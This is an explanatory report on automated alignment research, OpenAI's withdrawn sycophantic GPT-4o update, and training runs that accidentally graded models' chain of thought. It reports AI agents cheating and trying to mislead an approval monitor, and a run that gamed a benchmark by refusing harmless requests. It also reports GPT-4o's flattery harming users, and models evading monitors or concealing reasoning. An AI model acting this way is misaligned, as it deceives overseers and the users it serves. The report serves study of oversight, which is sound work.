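| Hallucination | Making claims that a source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answering confidently without knowing | 39% |
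| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best method for reducing deception illustrates the agents' work. The model could state a fact correctly, but would contradict it when a user offered a tip for a different answer or asked it to continue a passage that contained a falsehood. The agent trained the model on pairs of passages that differed only in that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. The model learned to correct the false statement and continue from the true one. Without the true examples, it might have learned to contradict every statement.

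The researchers then applied tests that the agents had not been able to practise on. The leaderboard's top method beat the untrained model on a hidden benchmark for each of the ten failures. The researchers also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents difficult situations and talks to the model under test, and a judge rates the worst behaviour. The trained models did better than the untrained ones for almost every failure and length of conversation. The methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers used the hidden-benchmark scores to choose which of the leading methods to test with Petri and on larger models.

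### The comparison with 28 researchers

Anthropic also paid 28 people to propose methods. They had worked in technical AI safety for an average of two and a half years, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea and submitted 30, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

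Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people could not run their ideas and improve them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero. A few rounds of testing might have fixed some of those ideas.

One of Anthropic's published comparisons is even less fair. Anthropic reported that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%, but the agents' figure averages the best method from each of several runs, while the human figure averages all six ideas. A fairer test would let people run experiments for the same number of hours, or would compare the agents' first proposals with the people's. The result mainly shows the advantage of cheap repetition, since an agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees and the researchers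 earned $150 an hour.

In the April experiment, agents did much better with different starting directions, but later results complicate that lesson. In August, Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose for themselves, and both groups did about equally well. In a separate test on jailbreaks, teams whose five agents each began with a different human idea did no better than teams with no human ideas, and their initial variety disappeared after about 20 methods. The April and August experiments differed in several ways, and a detailed human proposal may constrain an agent more than a vague direction does. Still, a laboratory would be unwise to treat the benefit of different starting points as established.

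### Cheating and how the researchers looked for it

The August team had safeguards against cheating by the agents. Before a method could run, one AI monitor checked whether its code used forbidden data, and another compared the code with the agent's written description. Agents had to write that description before they saw any results, so they couldn't invent a justification afterwards. The hidden test data was stored under a separate user account that the agents couldn't read.

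After the runs, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and flagged 39 of them (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases, an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. Ten cases involved training data that imitated a benchmark, and eight involved attempts to mislead the monitor that approved methods. Some cases fell into more than one group. Only one flagged method, a lucky repeat of a method that already worked, reached the top three on its leaderboard, and none became a reported result.

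The 2.4% includes only cheating that the monitor detected, so the true rate could be higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's reasoning still tends to reveal plans to cheat, but it warns that this may not hold for future models. The agents in this study were also not trying hard to avoid detection, so the low rate is weak evidence about a model that did try.

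### The trial on an early Claude Opus 4.8

In the last part of the study, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to improve a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The early version had received some initial training on good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. A company might similarly want to use its current model to improve its successor.

Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training procedure. It tackled all ten failures together, and the researchers rejected any attempt that made one of them significantly worse, made the model refuse more harmless requests, or made it show more awareness that it was being tested. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best used around 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on the Petri audit. The released Claude Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's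 full alignment training, closed 72%.

The evidence for the two models differs more than their scores do. Sonnet 5 searched for whatever raised its score on this audit, and the researchers report no hidden test of the winning solution. The 65% is also the best of more than 50 noisy attempts. Anthropic's production training has to cover many behaviours outside the ten failures, so equal scores here would leave much of its purpose untested. Chen and colleagues say the result does not directly apply to overall alignment.

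### Splitting the paper into claims

The August paper contains at least five claims that someone might act on, with very different evidence behind them.

| Claim | Decision that might depend on it | How people could test it | What a mistake would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score rose | Which method to develop next | Train and score the model again, in about an hour | A wasted experiment |
| The gain generalises | Whether to try the method on other models | New benchmarks and audits, in hours, though both are indirect | More wasted training runs |
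| Capability is preserved | Whether to release a model trained this way | More questions from existing tests, within hours | Worse answers until the company restores the old model |
| The gain survives further training | Whether to do safety training at an early stage | Continue training and repeat the audits, over days or longer | A repeat of the safety training, or harm to users if nobody checks again |
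| The method is fit for production | Whether to replace existing alignment training | Broad tests and a gradual release, over weeks or months | Harm to users and to later models, some of it permanent |

#### The score rose

Anyone with the released code and a suitable graphics processor can check this claim. As of early December 2026, no outside team appears to have published a replication of either experiment, but the August researchers' own leaderboards show hundreds of attempts that improved on the untrained models.

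The exact percentages are less certain than the improvement. When researchers pick the highest of many noisy scores, they tend to pick one that was raised by luck. If 150 methods were equally good and the random error in each score had a standard deviation of 3 points, the best score would be about 8 points too high on average. The real methods differed in quality, so the bias is probably smaller, and retraining the winners with new random seeds would help measure it. A team that only wants to know which method to try next can skip the retraining, because a small overestimate will rarely change its choice.

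#### The gain generalises

The results from the hidden benchmarks, Petri audits and larger models all support this claim, but another experiment in the same paper shows how a hidden benchmark can mislead. Chen and colleagues ran a team of agents against a single prompt-injection benchmark, and the winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. The method also closed 69.4% of the gap on InjecAgent, the benchmark that the researchers had kept hidden in the main experiment. On two other benchmarks that the agents had not used, it closed only 2.0% of the gap on one and made performance worse on the other (−11.9%).

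If InjecAgent had been the only check, this method would have looked like a general solution to prompt injection. The main runs are more convincing because their methods had to improve several benchmarks at once. In a repeat of the exercise on jailbreaks, three teams each improved on the single benchmark they were working on, but their winning methods had almost no average effect on three benchmarks they had not seen.

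The audits also cast doubt on how well the leaderboard score tracks safe behaviour. For two failures, deception and prompt injection, the researchers audited methods from different parts of the leaderboard and rated behaviour from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The untrained model scored 7.5 on deception. A method near the bottom of the leaderboard, which had slightly improved benchmark scores overall, scored 8.1, significantly worse than no training. One near the middle scored 5.4, and the winner scored 5.7. On prompt injection, the untrained model scored 8.7, the middle method 2.5 and the winner 2.1.

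In these two cases, agents gained most of the practical benefit by reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Chen and colleagues caution that four methods for each failure are too few to establish a pattern. But someone choosing between two high-ranking methods would be sensible to audit both before preferring the higher-scoring one.

#### Capability is preserved

The claim in Anthropic's summary that the agents found fixes "without degrading capabilities" is weaker than it first appears. The researchers tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and they rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on one of these tests fell entirely below the untrained model's.

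Those intervals are wide because each test has only a few hundred questions. A model that follows instructions correctly on 70% of 200 prompts has an interval of about 6 points on either side. The trained model's interval is similar, so the two overlap unless the score drops by about 13 points. Chen and colleagues put the threshold at roughly 11 to 13 points across their tests, and they acknowledge that the check can rule out a collapse in ability but cannot show that ability is unchanged.

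Instruction-following fell in all ten main runs, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Any one drop could be noise, but if the methods had no effect and the results were independent, the chance of all ten falling would be about 1 in 1,000. That figure overstates the evidence because the runs shared prompts and some starting models, so they weren't fully independent. Even so, a real loss is more plausible than noise. Mathematics scores also fell by 10 points in the reward-hacking run and by 5 in the social-bias run.

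A plausible cause of the loss is that a model trained to ignore pressure at the end of a question may learn to ignore everything there, including a harmless request to answer in a certain format. The agent that scored best on deception noted this risk and added examples to prevent it, but instruction-following still fell by about 10 points in that run.

Getting better evidence would take little extra work. Four times as many prompts would roughly halve the smallest drop that the check can detect, and comparing the two models prompt by prompt could make it more precise still. Chen and colleagues changed "preserving" to "largely preserving" in what seems to be the later version. The new wording fits the evidence better, but a company would want to know the size of the loss before releasing a model.

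#### The gain survives further training

The researchers did not test this claim. After safety training, a company may train a model for much longer on tasks such as writing software, which could weaken or reverse the improvement. Someone could test it by training the ten small models further on unrelated tasks and auditing them again. That would take days, and a good result on a small model would leave some doubt about a large one.

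An error in the claim is much less dangerous if the company always tests its models again at the end. It can then discover that the gain has disappeared and repeat the safety training, which may need only a few thousand examples. A company that relies on the earlier audit may learn about the problem from its users.

#### The method is fit for production

The trial on Opus 4.8 is the most direct evidence on this claim, but it leaves much untested. A production method must work on behaviours outside the ten alignment failures, including rare ones that may not appear in a few hundred conversations. It must also preserve abilities that the three tests did not measure, such as completing long programming projects. Chen and colleagues list most of these limitations.

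Mistakes could also spread further if a company replaced its existing alignment training with the agents' method. That model might help train later ones, and restoring an older version would not undo the new model's influence on them. A few hours of testing with Petri is not enough to determine whether that risk is acceptable.

Some other claims in the paper have weak support but need little attention. For instance, Chen and colleagues found that agents did worse on sycophancy when they couldn't read one another's results. But they tried each arrangement only once, and scores varied more between repeated runs than between arrangements. If the claim is wrong, a future team will have set up a forum it didn't need. Reviewers would do better to spend their time on the drop in instruction-following, which has stronger evidence and could affect users.

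### Whether a benchmark makes the work safe to automate

Chen and colleagues argue that this kind of research is comparatively safe to hand to agents. They contrast it with the hard-to-supervise tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues, where flawed human judgement could let an agent's mistakes through. Chen and colleagues' earlier wording was that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works".

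Testability gives some reason to trust automated findings. An agent's persuasive but mistaken report can fool a tired reviewer, but a separate program that tests the trained model does not use the report. In the August experiment, none of the eight attempts to mislead the approval monitor produced a top-three method. Fixed benchmarks also let researchers discard most bad ideas without reading them, which matters when agents produce 1,601 methods.

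But people had chosen the benchmarks, and they could have chosen badly. They inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark. Language models graded the answers on some of the benchmarks, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both auditor and judge in the Petri tests. The monitor that approved code was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the agents it checked, so both could miss the same problems. Chen and colleagues later replaced the reference to an objective benchmark with "pre-specified benchmarks or evaluations". The new wording is easier to defend because a test fixed in advance can still be wrong.

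Agents can also exploit a fixed test, as they learned to do in April. The August team had a similar problem when it asked 12 agents to spend a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once. The highest-scoring attempt reached 48.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect, partly by refusing harmless requests. The researchers had expected this and set a limit on such refusals, so they rejected the attempt. The best attempt that passed all their checks scored 21.6.

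Of the 73 attempts the researchers rejected in that run, 69 had broken the limit on refusals. Without the limit, the benchmark would have selected a model that looked much safer but was less useful. People had set the limit because they already knew about this problem. They didn't know about the shortcuts in April beforehand, and they may not anticipate the next one either.

The way Anthropic used the results also did much to limit the harm from errors. The agents mostly trained small models that nobody depended on. An accurate benchmark score would do little to protect users if a company took it as proof that a method was ready for production.

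The argument therefore justifies letting agents search through hundreds of methods without a person approving each one. It gives much less reason to skip human review before using a winning method on a deployed model, because by then there are only a few winners to examine. The benchmarks also deserve careful review before the search begins, because each set guided the choice among about 160 methods on average, and a flaw in one set could affect all the methods compared on it.

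## The ChatGPT update withdrawn after three days

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT based on good test results and began withdrawing it three days later. The update made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, noticeably sycophantic, so it flattered users and endorsed ideas it should have questioned. People judged the update fit to release after ordinary company testing, so that judgment was not an automated finding. But automatic scores supplied much of the evidence, as they did in Anthropic's two experiments, and unlike those experiments, the update reached hundreds of millions of people.

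### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained right away. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025). Their New York Times investigation drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

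By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced the flattery without retraining the model by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

### The training change

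OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes give a thumbs-up to a reply because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

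The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but together they may have made the model sycophantic. Neither of OpenAI's accounts reports an experiment that removed the changes one at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem the thumbs-up signal caused. Showing that each change was an improvement on its own could not justify the release, because the combined update might still have made the model worse.

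### The evidence before release

OpenAI's engineers made many candidate versions and kept the few with the best scores for intelligence and safety. They then ran A/B tests, in which small groups of users receive different versions and the company compares the results. A version known internally as HH did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back the next day.

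That result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up ratings, preferences between replies, and how much people use the product. A model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, even if its advice has become worse. The trial used new people and new conversations, but it rewarded the same thing as the training. Shortcuts still worked on harder test questions in Anthropic's April experiment for a similar reason.

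None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although its published rules for model behaviour already discouraged it. Such a test would have been quick to run. Anthropic had developed one in 2022, and by 2026 its agents could train a small model and score it for sycophancy in about an hour.

Before each release, OpenAI's experts talk to the new model at length to judge how it behaves, which staff call a "vibe check". OpenAI says that some testers felt this model was slightly off, but that the concern was more about tone and style, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, report from three employees that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. If those employees are right, OpenAI had a specific worry that it could have tested before the release.

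OpenAI went ahead because the trial users had liked the model, and it later called this the wrong decision. The programmer Simon Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated evaluations and A/B tests over the testers (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI could have postponed the release for a few days and measured what the testers were complaining about. The existing model was working, so a short delay would have done little harm. There is still a case for OpenAI's choice, since a company that blocked an update whenever a tester felt uneasy might release very little, and no published figure shows how often such unease is justified.

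### Changes to the release process

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, including those of personality, deception and hallucination, as reasons to block a release. Previously, the tests that could block a release had mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI also committed to blocking a release on experts' judgement even when the A/B results look good. It planned to offer an early trial to users who want to give direct feedback, and to publish fuller notes on each update, including small ones.

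OpenAI's promise to act on experts' judgement addresses the April mistake most directly and is the hardest to verify from outside, because the public rarely hears about blocked releases. The new sycophancy test is easier to check, but it covers a failure that OpenAI now knows about.

### What the rollback could not undo

OpenAI restored the old model in a day, but it could not withdraw the replies people had already read. It acknowledged that the update had fuelled anger, validated doubts and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some of them will have acted on its replies by sending an angry message, quitting a job or stopping treatment. In its two accounts of the update, OpenAI does not estimate how many. If one weekly user in 100,000 had acted on bad advice from the update, that would be 5,000 people.

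Even the technical reversal was incomplete, because the restored version, from late March, was itself too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledged this when he complained publicly about "the last couple of" updates. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Rolling back a system only helps to the extent that the previous version was sound, and each useful improvement since then adds to what a rollback would lose.

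### Which errors fast feedback catches

Users caught the flattery quickly because it was visible in single replies and it annoyed them. It also began suddenly, which made it easier to notice than a fault that had been there for weeks.

*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examines online discussions in which many users found ChatGPT's flattery irritating rather than harmful. Only about 1.4% of the discussion concerned addiction, and about 0.26% of users worried that praise was distorting how people saw themselves.

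Those low figures could mean that the deeper harms are rare, or that people who are harmed don't recognise it or don't mind. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which an AI that fully affirmed its users made them less willing to repair their relationships with other people and more trusting of the AI. A company that relies on users' ratings could mistake that harm for an improvement.

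OpenAI had warnings about slower harms well before April 2025, but it took much longer to make them part of its routine testing.

| Problem | Early warning at OpenAI | Part of standard release testing |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious flattery | Testers' doubts just before the April 2025 release | Promised in May 2025 |
| Emotional reliance | Users' dependence on Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology, around 2020 | Announced in October 2025 |
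| Reinforced delusions | Strange emails to company leaders in March 2025 from users who thought ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe | Announced in October 2025 |

Part of this delay was avoidable. OpenAI first studied its users' emotional attachment in late 2024, when it and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Lonely people may use ChatGPT more, so this doesn't show that ChatGPT caused those outcomes. But the study took only months, and OpenAI could have run one earlier. In spring 2025 its investigators were still searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for signs of psychological distress.

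OpenAI noticed the flattery within two days, but that speed was a poor guide to how long the slower harms would go unnoticed.

### What later studies measured

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show how many of these people ChatGPT harmed, because some would have had the same symptoms without it. OpenAI also warned that because such conversations are rare, small changes in method can change the estimates a lot.

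*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence on timing. It analyses 185 reports that a support group collected from people who believed a chatbot had harmed their mental health or that of someone close to them. About two-thirds involved ChatGPT. Clinicians judged that 102 of the reports described delusions, and in 50 of those the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm put it between April and September 2025.

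That period includes both the April update and the five months after the rollback began, so a few days of extreme flattery can't explain the pattern. Morrin and colleagues note that more people were using chatbots by then, and that OpenAI had given ChatGPT memory across conversations in April. The group also began collecting reports in August 2025, which may have favoured recent cases. The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to submit them, so they can't show how common such harm is or what caused it.

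Reports from relatives and friends were 38 percentage points more likely than first-hand reports to mention that the person had lost insight into their condition. People had typically been using a chatbot for a year, and their symptoms had lasted a median of four months. These findings suggest that a trial that asks users whether they like a reply is unlikely to detect such symptoms, as is a test that covers only short conversations.

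Checking a chatbot's facts may not be enough either. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) models a user who updates beliefs perfectly on the evidence and talks to a chatbot that favours whatever the user already thinks. Even this user can become confident of something false. Restricting the chatbot to true statements makes this less likely but does not prevent it, because the chatbot can still mislead by choosing which facts to mention. This is a mathematical result about an idealised user, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it does.

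OpenAI's later models do better on current tests. In the company's October 2025 comparison, clinicians found 39% fewer undesirable replies from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations, and 42% fewer in conversations about emotional reliance. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the watchdog group Common Sense Media, also found GPT-5 safer, but it still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. Both studies assessed the models' replies without following users to measure how much their health improved.

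### Withdrawing a model that people are attached to

Emotional reliance also made the model itself harder to withdraw. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then brought it back after some paying users said they preferred its warmth. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, when only 0.1% of users chose it each day, though outside developers kept access at the time (OpenAI, 2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reported that more than 20,000 people had signed petitions about the retirement. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users were making their own replacements.

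In April 2025, OpenAI took a day to restore the earlier version, which pleased the users who had complained. Retiring GPT-4o took about six months from the first attempt. The longer people use a system, the more harm its removal may do to those who depend on it, so a decision that is easy to reverse in its first week may become harder to reverse later.

### What the lawsuits allege

Adam Raine, a California teenager, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged him and helped him plan his death. He had begun discussing suicide with it in March, before the withdrawn update was released. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations and said it was working to make ChatGPT more supportive in a crisis.

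More suits followed. Plaintiffs in a November 2025 filing, included with San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to foster psychological dependency by making it more sycophantic, having it remember intimate details and giving it human-like mannerisms. The court agreed in February 2026 to coordinate 12 cases. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) reported another suit in October, which alleges that a woman tapered off her epilepsy medication with ChatGPT's help before she died. No court has tested the allegation that this contributed to her death.

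State governments make broader allegations. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed in June, calls sycophancy a design feature and alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while knowing its dangers. Eight more states sued in October. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports their allegations that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect, that it has built age-specific protections many competitors lack, and that it will keep adding safeguards. The Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026) notes that all the conduct the states allege may predate the teenagers' version of ChatGPT that OpenAI introduced in August 2026, though the states doubt that the current product is any safer.

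These suits mostly concern ChatGPT's behavior over months or years, not the few days in April. They could bring out internal records that settle some of the questions about cause, but that would take a long time. In August 2026, more than 15 months after the rollback, the judge in the coordinated California cases was still approving the plaintiffs' legal leadership, as MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

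## Training runs that accidentally graded models' reasoning

Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days because they could read it in the replies. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed a training error whose effects, if any, would be much harder to see. During reinforcement learning, the systems that scored their models could sometimes read the models' reasoning as well as their answers. OpenAI's staff investigated and concluded that the error had probably done no substantial damage. Although this is not an automated finding, it is a good example of a safety claim that is slow to test and hard to correct.

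### Why developers read the reasoning

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Developers give this text to a monitor, usually another language model, which looks for signs of cheating or other misbehaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this as typical practice in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

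Actions alone can be hard to interpret. As OpenAI points out, a person can't realistically check 10,000 lines of complex code written by a better programmer. But when a model is about to cheat on a coding task, its reasoning may include one plain sentence that reveals the plan. In later tests, OpenAI found that monitors with access only to actions and outputs did far worse than monitors with access to the reasoning, and that longer reasoning made models easier to monitor.

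Reasoning text also helps investigators after an incident. When Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a security test, it repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it believed it was in a simulation. Anthropic could compare those statements with the clear evidence that the model was on the real internet.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) expresses little confidence that any leading model's written reasoning describes its thinking fully and accurately. Anthropic relies on the narrower claim that a model generally has to write down a long series of steps to benefit from them. If so, the text should reveal complicated schemes better than simple misconduct. AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, often without mentioning it in its reasoning.

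Grading a model's reasoning can make it less informative. Suppose a grader lowers the score whenever a model writes that it is going to cheat. Reinforcement learning will then favour attempts without that sentence, including attempts in which the model cheats anyway. The developers will see fewer admissions, but they won't know whether the model is cheating less or only admitting it less often. Rewarding reasoning that looks pleasant creates the same problem.

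A model's reasoning text resembles a held-out test because it is most useful if training has never scored it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) describes monitoring this text as a promising but fragile way to watch for bad intentions, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions might affect it.

### What Anthropic disclosed

In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. An episode is one attempt at a training task, and reward code is the software that scores it. This code sometimes included preference models, which estimate how good a response is. The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its graphical interface, office work, and a small set of STEM problems. The same error affected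 Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The 8% figure measures how often graders were exposed to the reasoning, not how often the reasoning changed the score. Code that only compares a final number with the correct answer would ignore the reasoning, but a preference model might score the response differently because of it.

The error affected three models and "went unnoticed for a long time", according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought). An earlier, separate error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of samples during the training of Opus 4.6, concentrated near the end. Claude Opus 4's reasoning was also exposed, apparently because Anthropic had not been clear about whether it wanted to avoid this.

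Redwood Research guesses that inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward code received would have revealed the larger error, provided the inspector knew to look for it. If that error affected 8% of episodes, the chance that 100 random ones would include none is about 1 in 4,000. The smaller error would have been much harder to find this way, because 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one. Redwood Research also estimates that building a process to catch most faulty training tasks in advance would have taken a couple of person-weeks, though it calls its account speculative.

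### What OpenAI disclosed

In the same post, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning out of training scores. OpenAI later reported that it had made a similar mistake. It had built a system that detects when training grades the chain of thought. Using it to scan past training runs, OpenAI found that some graders, language models that score transcripts, had been able to see the reasoning.

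Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* ("RL" is reinforcement learning) lists GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Instant among the affected models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the trajectories (records of single attempts). The scan covered completed runs, so the error went unnoticed at least until those runs ended.

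Testing whether a grader can see a model's reasoning is quick and safe. A company can read samples, or it can follow Redwood Research's suggestion to change only the reasoning in a transcript and check whether the score changes. Yet at both companies, nobody ran such a test in time to keep the error out of models that the public or selected customers later used.

What the exposure did to the models is a separate question, and much harder to answer.

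### OpenAI's search for damage

OpenAI first compared graders that had access to the model's reasoning with graders that did not. Access had no easily measured effect on the rewards. The two kinds of grader agreed with each other about as often as two graders without access whose instructions differed slightly.

OpenAI then tested the models themselves for monitorability, which AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what an AI system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Scores on OpenAI's monitorability test suite stayed fairly constant during the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

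Finally, OpenAI ran experiments on how much grading it takes to change a model's reasoning. Different amounts of reinforcement learning failed to change properties of the text such as how confident it sounded. All but one of the experiments graded the reasoning in more samples than the accident did in any released model.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. Its reviewer estimated that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern the error would otherwise have raised about deploying these models. The evidence rules out a large and obvious effect, which had been a real possibility.

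### What OpenAI's tests could have missed

The comparison between graders isn't sensitive enough to detect a small effect. If two graders with slightly different instructions already disagree 3% of the time, another 1% of scores changing because a grader saw the reasoning would go unnoticed. A small effect could still matter in a very large training run. Redwood Research supposes that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning might have used ten trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. If the grader scored 1.5% of those tokens and the reasoning changed 1% of its scores, the error would have affected 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published the size of the run, which is commercially sensitive.

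The monitorability score could also miss a narrow change. Redwood Research describes a hypothetical case in which a model mentions a misaligned wish for power in 0.1% of the trajectories that the faulty grader scores, and the grader marks down only those. They would make up 15 in every million trajectories in the whole run. (The review gives a figure ten times as high, which appears to be an arithmetic slip.) Over time the model stops mentioning the wish, but its monitorability score would barely move because the rest of its reasoning stays the same.

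Redwood Research puts the probability of this kind of suppression at roughly 3%. OpenAI's staff told the reviewer that they also thought the hypothetical case unlikely, but could not share their reasons. They may have read enough transcripts, or had other models read enough, to know that the transcripts contained no such statements.

Even in the hypothetical case, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it. OpenAI's conclusion therefore contains at least two claims, and the evidence supports one of them much better:

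- Monitors that read these models' reasoning will still catch harmful actions about as well as before.
- If these models had bad goals, their reasoning would still mention them.

OpenAI's monitorability score is fairly directly relevant to the first claim. The second claim matters to anyone who treats a lack of alarming statements as a sign that a model is safe, but none of the published tests measured changes in statements that rare.

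Redwood Research asked for new versions of the deliberate-grading experiments to test whether a model stops making occasional remarks about its own misalignment. It also asked how much the average reward changed when the grader could see the reasoning, compared with the normal spread of rewards. That figure would give a much better limit on how strong the pressure could have been.

How convincing the case looks also depends on how much a reader trusts OpenAI. The reviewer thought the post looked very reasonable to someone who assumes the missing details would support it, but not at all convincing to someone who suspects selective reporting. Outside review improved the evidence, because OpenAI shared an early draft and then added answers to the reviewer's most important questions.

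### What Anthropic's tests show

Anthropic made a weaker claim. It did not know whether the error had significantly affected Mythos Preview's reasoning, but thought it plausible that the error had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without writing its thoughts down.

Mythos Preview's test results were mixed. When researchers replaced its reasoning on mathematics problems with a paraphrase, it did just as well, which suggests that it relied on the ordinary meaning of the text. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model tries to complete a secret task alongside an ordinary one, it escaped detection in about 3.8% of the attempts with long chains of thought, up from roughly zero for earlier models. But it was worse than Opus 4.6 at keeping a password secret over a long conversation.

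The rise to 3.8% could have come from the error, from Mythos Preview's far greater general ability, or from both. Opus 4.6 isn't a clean comparison because it had been through the same faulty training.

*Transformer*'s *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reported another gap between Mythos Preview's reasoning and what it wrote. In about 29% of transcripts from behavioural tests, tools that read the model's internal signals indicated that it suspected it was being tested but didn't write this. Nobody has shown that the grading error caused this gap. The method is still promising because it lets researchers check what a model writes against its internal signals.

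### Why a better test would be slow

The most direct test would be to train the same model again without the error and compare the two copies. For a large model, that means repeating an expensive stage of training. The difference might also show up very rarely. If the unaffected copy mentioned a bad goal once in 10,000 transcripts, researchers would have to examine about 30,000 of its transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one mention, and more to show that the affected copy mentioned it less often.

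Reading more transcripts may not help without a copy of the model trained without the grading. A model whose reasoning never mentions a bad goal may not have one, or it may have one that training taught it not to mention. The transcripts would look the same in both cases, and ordinary use might never reveal a wrong conclusion about which is true.

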